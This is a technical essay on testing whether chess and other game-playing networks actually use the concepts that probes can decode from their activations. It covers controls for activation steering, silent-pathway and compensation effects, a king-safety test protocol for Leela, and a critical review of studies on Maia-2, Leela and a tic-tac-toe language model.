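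One random direction is also too few for a control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used only one, and it lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. An edit that is no better than a random direction still has a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of beating all *n* random directions, which is 4.8% for 20 directions and 2% for the 50 that Sandmann and colleagues used.

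*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) makes the comparison stricter by adjusting each random direction until it changes the output on unrelated prompts as much as the real edit does. The real edits still had an average effect of 0.124, while the controls had effects near zero. A chess version would scale random directions until they change Leela's move probabilities in quiet endgames as much as a king-safety edit does.

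### Placebo concepts

A placebo direction represents a concept that could easily be mistaken for the target. If the target is a pin, for example, the placebo could be the alignment of king and bishop. In *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, the placebo had a larger effect than the target. The paper lists random-direction controls among the kinds of evidence that can overstate a concept's influence on behaviour.

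*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) uses the vector for one ethical framework as the control for another. Two such directions often overlap. If *a* and *b* have length 1 and the cosine between them is *c*, each is the sum of a shared part and a specific part:

shared = (a + b)/2, with squared length (1 + c)/2

specific = ±(a − b)/2, with squared length (1 − c)/2

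If the directions for "White's king is unsafe" and "Black has the initiative" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, then 90% of each direction's squared length lies along their average. An edit along either direction therefore mostly tests this shared part. Editing only along the part of a direction that remains after removing the average would test what distinguishes the two concepts.

The network may use the placebo concept too, so it is fairer to compare each edit with the board change it represents. Giving both edits the same length can also be misleading. If adding a pin on the board moves the activations by 2 units along the pin direction, and adding an alignment moves them by 10 units along the alignment direction, then an edit of length 10 is equivalent to adding five pins in the first direction or one alignment in the second.

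### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

Training a probe on shuffled labels tests whether it is fitting noise. Training one on an untrained network's activations tests whether the probe itself computes the concept from board information. These controls assess whether the concept can be decoded from the network's activations, but they don't test whether the network uses it.

Shuffled labels also provide a better comparison for edits than random directions. The experimenter keeps the same positions, shuffles which ones are labeled as having the concept, and recomputes the difference between class means. The resulting direction tends to point where real activations vary, whereas a random one mostly points where they hardly vary. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), which steers models playing simple strategic games, includes this kind of control, with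 three shuffles.

A control direction built by randomly reversing the signs of pair differences can still contain some of the target direction, as *SteerCheck* (2026) points out. Suppose every matched pair differs by exactly the same vector. Randomly swapping the labels within pairs shortens the average difference but leaves it on the same line, so rescaling it to the original length restores the real direction, possibly reversed. Swapping the labels in exactly half of the pairs avoids this because the common part cancels.

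### Side effects and the normal range

Probes for other concepts can show whether a king-safety edit has also changed what the network represents about material or mobility. In their AlphaZero study, McGrath and colleagues point out that changing one chess concept on the board can alter many others. Exposing a king, for example, also gives the opponent more checks. A king-safety edit should therefore change the other concepts about as much as changing king safety on the board does.

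Another useful control is to test the edit on positions where the concept should hardly matter. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* includes games of this kind as controls. For king safety, endgames without queens would work. If the edit lowers White's evaluation just as much there, it has probably changed something more general than king safety.

Range checks ask whether the edited activations could occur in a real position. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure an edit as a fraction of the natural difference between two matched inputs. If the projection along the concept direction is *a* in one position and *a′* in its partner, setting it to *v* gives the fraction

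k = (v − a) / (a′ − a)

At k = 1, the edit moves the projection exactly as far as changing the input does. In the earlier example, the projection averaged 5 with a pin and 3 without one. Erasing it sets v = 0, so k = (0 − 5)/(3 − 5) = 2.5, and the edit overshoots by moving the projection 2.5 times as far as changing the input does. For a pair with projections of 5 and 4.6, k would be 12.5. Erasure thus makes edits of very different strengths in different positions, and the strongest are often on pairs whose projections barely differ.

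Copying values from a real position tends to keep the network closer to its normal states than ablation does, which is partly why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. But an edited vector can still be abnormal when its projection is normal, because the edited value may never occur together with the rest of the activations. Measuring the distance from each edited vector to its nearest neighbours among real vectors would reveal the worst cases.

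### Choosing the strength and layer

Sandmann and colleagues tried 12 steering strengths at each layer, which would make 180 settings per concept across Leela's 15 layers. If 180 edits had no real effect and each measured change had an independent random error of 0.3 percentage points, the best edit would still appear to gain about 0.8 points.

They avoided most of this problem by choosing the strengths on one set of puzzles and testing them on another, for the random directions as well as the real ones. They singled out layer 13 and one concept after seeing the held-out results, so a little selection bias remains, but it hardly matters because the gain was 3.8 points and varied by only 0.2 across splits.

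### Edits that wake a silent pathway

An edit can pass all of these controls and still work through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three internal activations:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero, although it would affect the output if it were not.

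Suppose a network's activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x = 5, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Patching from the second input into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0), because the projections differ by 4/√2. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The difference in projections comes from h₁ and the change in output comes from h₂, although neither contributes to the output in the normal computation.

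Comparing the edit with a change of input doesn't reveal this, because their effects match perfectly. An edit can therefore reproduce the effect of a board change and still be misleading about how the network normally works.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which two people go somewhere and one of them, named again, gives something to the other, so the correct answer is the name that appears only once. They searched a feed-forward layer for a direction that represents which name came first. This layer expands 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reduces them to 768, so at least three quarters of the expanded space cannot affect its output.

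| Patch in GPT-2 Small | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

The numbers measure how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% reverses that preference on average. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means unable to affect three attention heads that earlier work had linked to the task. In the feed-forward layer, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole layer did not weaken the preference at all. The researchers could find a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They recommend making these edits in the residual stream, where the effect survived both checks.

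#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for silent pathways can reject genuine directions. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify h₃ as an illusion.

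The calculation depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so it does better on the test than the genuine one. If both are rescaled to length 1, each gives 5, and the test flags neither. The tiny network therefore supports the claim that this test is unreliable, at least when a network outputs only a single number.

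Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the feed-forward patch changed only 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter even if patching it alone does not change the answer. Both points are reasonable, but the failure of the whole-layer patch is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on how one splits the direction.

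The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues replicated the residual-stream result, changing about 70% of answers, and they regard the feed-forward directions as facts about the network's geometry rather than illusions. For deciding whether the network uses a concept, whether a direction is called an illusion matters less than whether the route carries information in normal operation. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues still described the silent-pathway claim as contested.

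In Leela, the safest place for an edit is the residual stream after a complete layer. The vectors of all 64 squares together contain everything that later layers receive from the board, whereas information can bypass any single square. The experimenter should also copy all the activations at the edited location from the partner position. If copying them all has much less effect than editing along one direction, a silent pathway is a likely explanation.

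### Later layers that compensate

Later layers can hide the effect of removing a concept, which can lead to the opposite error of concluding that the network does not use it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer's logit.

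After an earlier layer was disabled, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, also reduced it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. With the same compensation, if removing a concept directly lowered the logit by 1, an experimenter would see a fall of only 0.3. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so practice with missing parts does not explain the result.

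Ahmad and colleagues propose a simpler mechanism. They tested four language models on true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the signal for the verdict. They then changed this signal gradually and measured the contributions of 81 later directions. If a backup switched on only after damage, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead, contributions changed roughly in a straight line:

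contribution = constant + γ × signal

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions, and it was negative for 52 of those. These 52 directions oppose the signal even in the unedited model. Removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like a repair of the edit's effect. The evidence comes mainly from one task, and the linear fit holds only within the normal range of activations.

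A counterweight does not hide a network's use of a concept when the experimenter compares the effect of editing the activations with the effect of changing the board. Suppose that one component adds 1 pawn to the evaluation for a safe king and a counterweight subtracts 0.7. Exposing the king on the board then lowers the evaluation by 0.3, and so does removing the king-safety signal from the activations. A separate backup can hide use, because exposing the king on the board affects both copies of the information, while the edit may affect only one.

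Two further edits can help detect a backup. The experimenter can write the concept into a position that lacks it, since Heimersheim and Nanda note that restoring either of two redundant parts is enough to recover the behaviour. The experimenter can also repeat the edit at every later layer so that none can reintroduce the old value, though this disturbs the network more.

### A protocol for king safety

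The following test asks whether Leela uses the exposure of a castled king. It applies the controls in order.

1. **Build legal sets of four boards.** Start from middlegames with queens on the board, with White's king on g1 and a pawn on g2. Advance the pawn to g4 to expose the king. Then make the same pawn move with the king on b1, where it matters much less. Keep sets with equal material, no checks and no immediate captures. With *y* as the output, the effect to reproduce is

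   Δ(board) = [y(g1, g4) − y(g1, g2)] − [y(b1, g4) − y(b1, g2)]

2. **Split the sets by game.** Use one part to find directions, another to choose the layer and squares, and the last for the final test.

3. **Train the probe.** Compare its accuracy with the raw board, shuffled labels and an untrained network. Don't choose the layer by probe accuracy.

4. **Make the edit.** Compute the same difference of differences for the activations and average it. Add the result once to the residual stream of the position with the king on g1 and the pawn on g2. This fixes the strength at one natural step.

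5. **Run the comparisons.** Repeat with at least 50 random directions, balanced shuffles, and placebo directions for space, mobility and "White is losing". Check the side effects, the range and the effect of copying all the activations at the edited location.

6. **Record both outputs.** For the value head, use the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. For the policy head, use the log-odds of moves that are legal on both boards, and judge the two heads separately.

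7. **Compare with the board.** On the final sets, divide the average Δ(edit) by the average Δ(board) to get a share, and check whether the two also rise and fall together from set to set.

The thresholds below are somewhat arbitrary, but they have to be fixed before step 7.

| Verdict | Result required |
|---|---|
| Used | The 95% interval for the share lies between 50% and 150%. The edit follows the board changes more closely than any placebo or random edit, fades in endgames without queens, and passes the side-effect, range and silent-pathway checks. |
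| Unused | The board change has a clear effect and a new probe confirms that the edit changed the concept. The interval for the share lies between −20% and 20% at every layer, including when the experimenter writes in a safe king or repeats the edit at later layers. |
| Undecided | Anything else, such as a placebo that does equally well, a share of 35%, or a board change with no clear effect. |

Suppose that exposing the king lowers the value by 8 percentage points, and the edit's effect varies between sets with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 400 final sets, the edit's average effect has a margin of error of about 1 point, or 12% of the 8-point board effect. With only 50 sets, the margin would be about 35% of the board effect, and the result would be undecided even if the edit did nothing.

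## How often decodable concepts go unused

Nobody knows yet how many of the concepts that probes can decode from a chess network are used by the network. No published study seems to have taken a broad, unselected list of decodable concepts and edited each one to see whether the output changes as it should. Researchers have instead tested a few concepts that interested them, or a longer list with a method that doesn't measure use.

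### Why there is no single rate

The share of decodable concepts that go unused depends heavily on which concepts are on the list. Jiao and colleagues probed Maia-2 for 172 concepts. Of these, 64 have the form "the opponent has a piece on this square with more attackers than defenders", one for each square, and another 64 describe the same threat to the player's own pieces. If Maia-2 used all 128 of these and none of the other 44, 26% of the list would be unused. Counting each family of 64 as a single concept would raise the figure to 96% with no change in the network.

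Whether a concept counts as used can also depend on which output is measured. In *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, the pin edit often changed the predicted value but rarely the recommended move.

The strength of the edit also affects how many concepts count as unused. Lin and colleagues found that the effects of features in Leela BT4 are almost linear, so a feature that changes the top move's probability by 3 percentage points at one strength would change it by about 6 at twice that strength. With a threshold of 5 points, the feature would count as unused in a study that made the weaker edit but as used in one that made the stronger edit.

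Null results are especially hard to count, because the network may hold the information in several places or the experimenter may have edited a poor direction. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), which is not about chess, restricted linear probes to the directions with the most influence on later layers. The probes' median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but they were much better for steering, particularly in early and middle layers. An experimenter who used only the unrestricted probes would have underestimated how much the probed concepts can affect the output.

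Such misses can badly distort a rate. Suppose that a network uses 80% of its decodable concepts, and that a test recognises all the unused ones but misses a quarter of the used ones. The test would classify

20% + 0.25 × 80% = 40%

of the concepts as unused, which is twice the true rate. Mistakes in the other direction are possible as well. Ablating one attention head in Maia-3 seemed to show that the network had a fork detector, until *Fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* found that the head affects knight moves much more generally.

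### Maia-2 at low ratings

The Maia-2 study probes more concepts than any other chess study with interventions. Maia-2 takes the players' ratings as an input, but they affect only the attention in its two transformer blocks. The final layer, which produces the move scores, is the same at every rating.

Jiao and colleagues compared 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, on identical boards. Their list of concepts includes the 128 about single squares, along with forks, pins, king and queen safety, and positional features such as connected rooks. For example, they count a king as in danger if the opponent attacks at least five of the squares around it.

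Each concept, setting and block had its own probe, trained on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. Guessing would therefore give 50% accuracy, while the probes averaged about 96%. Probes trained at the highest setting still reached about 93% on activations from the lowest, so Maia-2 represents the concepts in much the same way at both settings.

The study reports no probes on an untrained network. Maia-2 receives the board as input, so it's unclear how much of the 96% depends on what the network learned in training. This is a gap in the evidence that the concepts are decodable in the sense used here, but it matters less for the comparison between ratings.

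#### Positions chosen for their blunders

For the intervention experiments, Jiao and colleagues ran Maia-2 on positions from Lichess games at all 11 rating settings. They kept positions where its choice changes from a worse move to the engine's best move as the rating rises, and never changes back. The move at the lowest setting also had to be a blunder, meaning it reduced winning chances by more than 10 percentage points. This left about 1.15 million positions.

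For each concept, they then kept the positions where the concept was present, the best move addressed it, and the lowest-rated move did not. For example, a move addresses a threat to a piece if it moves or defends that piece. Of the 172 concepts, 71 had at least 500 such positions.

At ratings below the point where Maia-2 switches to the best move, 93.7% of its moves in these positions ignored the concept. This may look like a rate of non-use, but it is largely a result of the selection. At the lowest setting the figure is 100% by construction, because Jiao and colleagues excluded any position where the move addressed the concept. The 93.7% therefore says little about how often Maia-2 ignores threats in ordinary positions. (The paper also has a figure of 93.6%, which is the share of the 1.15 million positions with at least one concept that lower settings fail to address and higher ones address.)

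The selection also lowers the baseline for the other results. At ratings below 1200, Maia-2 found the best move in 14.4% of the positions, but this band combines two settings, and the selection forces the score at the lower one to be zero.

A move can also fail to address a threat even if the network uses its representation of that threat. Suppose representing an attack on a knight raises the probability of a move that saves the knight from 5% to 30%, but a capture that doesn't save it still has 40%. The network chooses the capture, even though the concept had a large effect on the policy.

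#### Retraining the output layer

In the experiment described earlier, Jiao and colleagues retrained the final layer for each concept. This raised the share of best moves in the lowest band to 82.8%. At ratings below the original switching point, the share of moves that ignored the concept fell from 93.7% to 4.1%, and the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0%.

The new layer might have learned to correct for peculiarities of the low-rating activations, so they trained another version only on activations from the highest setting. It still found 80.0% of the best moves in the lowest band. The information needed to choose these moves is therefore available at low ratings in nearly the same form as at high ones, though this doesn't show that the original layer used it.

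It is also debatable whether the retrained layers depend on the concepts themselves. Each layer did well on positions for its own concept, but it did worse than the original layer on positions for other concepts in all but the lowest band. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that each layer had specialised in its concept.

A simpler shortcut could produce the same pattern. If the concept is an underdefended enemy piece on f3, the best move in every training position deals with that piece, often by capturing it. A layer could do well by favouring captures on f3, but it would then do badly on positions about other squares. Adding positions where the piece on f3 is underdefended but capturing it is a mistake would help distinguish these explanations.

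#### Amplifying sparse features

The steering experiment is better evidence, because it leaves Maia-2's weights in place. Jiao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the output of the feed-forward layer in the second block, averaged over tokens. For each concept, they ranked the features by how well each one predicted it. They multiplied the activations of up to 20 top-ranked features by a factor between 2 and 20, choosing the number of features and the factor on separate training positions.

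This raised the share of best moves in the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for randomly chosen features. The share of moves that ignored the concept fell from 93.7% to 48.6%, compared with 83.8% for random features.

The random features are a weak control, though. Multiplying an activation of zero does nothing, and most features in a sparse autoencoder are zero on any given position. Many of the random edits may therefore have amplified little or nothing, while the concept features tend to be active when the concept is present. A stricter comparison would amplify equally active features that represent a different concept.

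Jiao and colleagues also chose the settings that most often produced the best move. Their result shows that these features can improve the move, but they had no changed board from which to predict how large the improvement should be. The result is decent evidence that the features influence the policy, but weaker evidence that Maia-2 uses the named concepts.

They conclude that the rating changes how Maia-2 uses concepts it represents at every rating, though they don't claim this is the rating's only effect. If they are right, the share of concepts that go unused would depend on the rating setting, even within one network. Similarly, Litman found that the rating changes which layers of Maia-3 contribute most to a fork's score.

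### The sweep over Stockfish terms

Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela T82 using a much less selective list of concepts, which covers every term in Stockfish 8's evaluation function. Each of the 31 terms has a middlegame value, an endgame value and a blend of the two, which makes 93 variants. Six of these, the endgame values for queens and for space, are zero in every position and so have no direction. That leaves 87 directions, which they tested at every layer on 10,000 puzzles.

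The paper doesn't give the number of the 87 that beat the random directions. It plots a curve for each variant and reports that the terms unrelated to safety had smaller and less consistent effects.

A count based on these plots would be hard to interpret anyway. The band around the random baseline is a 95% confidence interval across 50 directions. If this is an interval for their average, as the description suggests, it is much narrower than the spread of the individual directions. Suppose that the solve rates of random directions follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The top of the band would then be only

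1.96s / √50 ≈ 0.28s

above the average, and about 39% of random directions would also lie above it.

The 87 directions are not independent tests either. Nine of the 31 terms combine two others on the list, the player's and the opponent's versions of a concept such as king safety, and Stockfish's total evaluation combines almost all of the terms. The gradient for a sum of two terms is the sum of their gradients, so the directions for these combined terms are mixtures of the directions for the others.

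The ranking of the terms is more reliable than a count would be. Sandmann and colleagues randomly split the puzzles in half 200 times, each time using one half to choose the best combination of term, layer and strength. They chose a safety-related term every time, and in 180 of the splits it was the opponent's threats at layer 13. With the chosen settings, the network solved an average of 92.3% of the other half, compared with 88.6% without steering.

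Even an exact count would measure steerability, not how many probed concepts Leela uses. A steering direction of this kind can exist even if Leela doesn't represent the term, as derived earlier. The sweep also didn't include training probes for these terms in Leela, so it doesn't establish which of them are decodable.

A term that Leela uses could also fail the test. The outcome is the number of puzzles solved at the best-performing strength, positive or negative. Leela almost certainly uses something close to material, for example. If it already gives material about the right weight, changing that weight in either direction might lose as many puzzles as it gains, and the term would look ineffective even though Leela uses it.

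### Whose turn it is in tic-tac-toe

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, October 2026) seems at first to show a decodable concept going unused. Nagar and Tan used reinforcement learning to train three small language models to choose tic-tac-toe moves from a written description of the board. A linear probe could decode whose turn it was without error, even before this training.

The models answered with numbers from 1 to 9 for X's moves and from 10 to 18 for O's, so an edit that made a model treat one player's turn as the other's should move its answer from one range to the other. Nagar and Tan took the difference between the average activations for the two players and added multiples of it at each of six layers. The answer never switched ranges. Adding random directions of the same length disrupted the answers at extreme strengths, so edits of that size could affect the output.

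However, the model must use whose turn it is in some form. After training, the best version of the largest model chose a legal move 100% of the time when it received the board in ordinary language, and a move in the wrong range is illegal. The failed edit therefore shows that this direction does not control the answer by itself, as Nagar and Tan also conclude. The prompt states whose turn it is, so later layers may have read it from there again. A new probe after the edit would help test whether the edit changed the model's representation of the turn at all.

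They also used activation patching to find where the model decides on its move. They built 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one opposing piece and had different best moves. When they copied the layer 25 (of 28) activations at the answer position from one board to the other, the model chose the first board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the patch. Copying from an unrelated board transferred its move in 12 cases. The same patch had no effect at layers 13, 17 and 21.

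Information about the board therefore becomes decisive at the answer position only late in the network. But the patch at layer 25 may copy a move the model has already computed, which would reveal little about the concepts used to compute it.

A better candidate for an unused property is whether legal play could have produced the board. Probes separated possible boards from impossible ones perfectly at every layer, but the model proposed ordinary moves on both. This is unsurprising, since nobody had trained it to flag impossible boards, and the two kinds differ partly in simple piece counts. Nagar and Tan did not edit this property, so the evidence that the model doesn't use it is only behavioural.

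### The studies side by side

The table lists the main experiments on board-game networks, including two in which researchers did not edit activations. The last column gives the strongest comparison that supports each result, or the main comparison that the result lacks or fails.

| Study and network | Concept | Decodable | Effect on evaluation | Effect on move | Strongest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
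| Jiao and colleagues, Maia-2 | 71 concepts | about 96% accuracy across the full list, no untrained baseline | not reported | best moves in the lowest band rise from 14.4% to 42.7% | beats random features |
| Sandmann and colleagues, Leela T82 | 31 Stockfish terms | not tested | not reported | puzzles solved rise from 88.6% to 92.4% with the best term | best terms beat 50 random directions |
| *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, searchless transformer | pin to the king | yes, against three baselines | clear change | rarely changes | fails the placebo comparison |
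| Lin and colleagues, Leela BT4 | pawn on g2, in one position | yes | not reported | 96% of the effect of removing the pawn | matches the changed board |
| Look-ahead patching, Leela T82 | square of the third move | 92%, against 15% without training | log-odds of winning fall by 0.49 | log-odds of the best move fall by up to 1.88 | exceeds patches on other squares |
| Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero | 14 strategic themes | vectors separate better lines from worse ones | not reported | share of correct moves can rise | lacks a test with another theme's vector |
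| Board edits, chess language models | piece on a square | 95–99.6% of squares | no such output | legal moves on the edited board rise from about 41% to about 90% | some moves are legal only on the edited board |
| Balogh and Jelasity, chess language models | board in the last layer | yes | no such output | weak link to the next move | no edit |
| Nagar and Tan, tic-tac-toe language model | whose turn it is | without error | no such output | answer never switches player | random edits of equal length disrupt the answer |
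| Pálsson and Björnsson, Stockfish's network | six concepts, by retraining | to varying degrees | values of some pieces shift | up to 31.6 Elo lost | made-up concept costs almost nothing |

The g2 pawn and the board edits come closest to showing use as defined here. Both concern where the pieces stand, which a network either receives directly or needs in order to play legally. The table doesn't establish whether the networks use concepts that require more chess analysis, such as pins, threats and king safety.

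No row of the table shows that a network leaves a decodable concept unused. Intervening on the direction for whose turn it is had no effect, but the model must use the turn somehow, because it plays legal moves. The board representation in the last layer may no longer affect the next move, but edits to earlier layers show that similar models use the board before that point.

The rows can't be averaged into a rate either, because they measure different things and researchers chose many of the concepts and positions expecting an effect. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to fix a list of decodable concepts in advance, sample from it at random, and apply the same test and thresholds to each sampled concept. If the test found 10 of 50 sampled concepts unused, the 95% interval for the rate would run from about 11% to 33%, even if the test made no mistakes.
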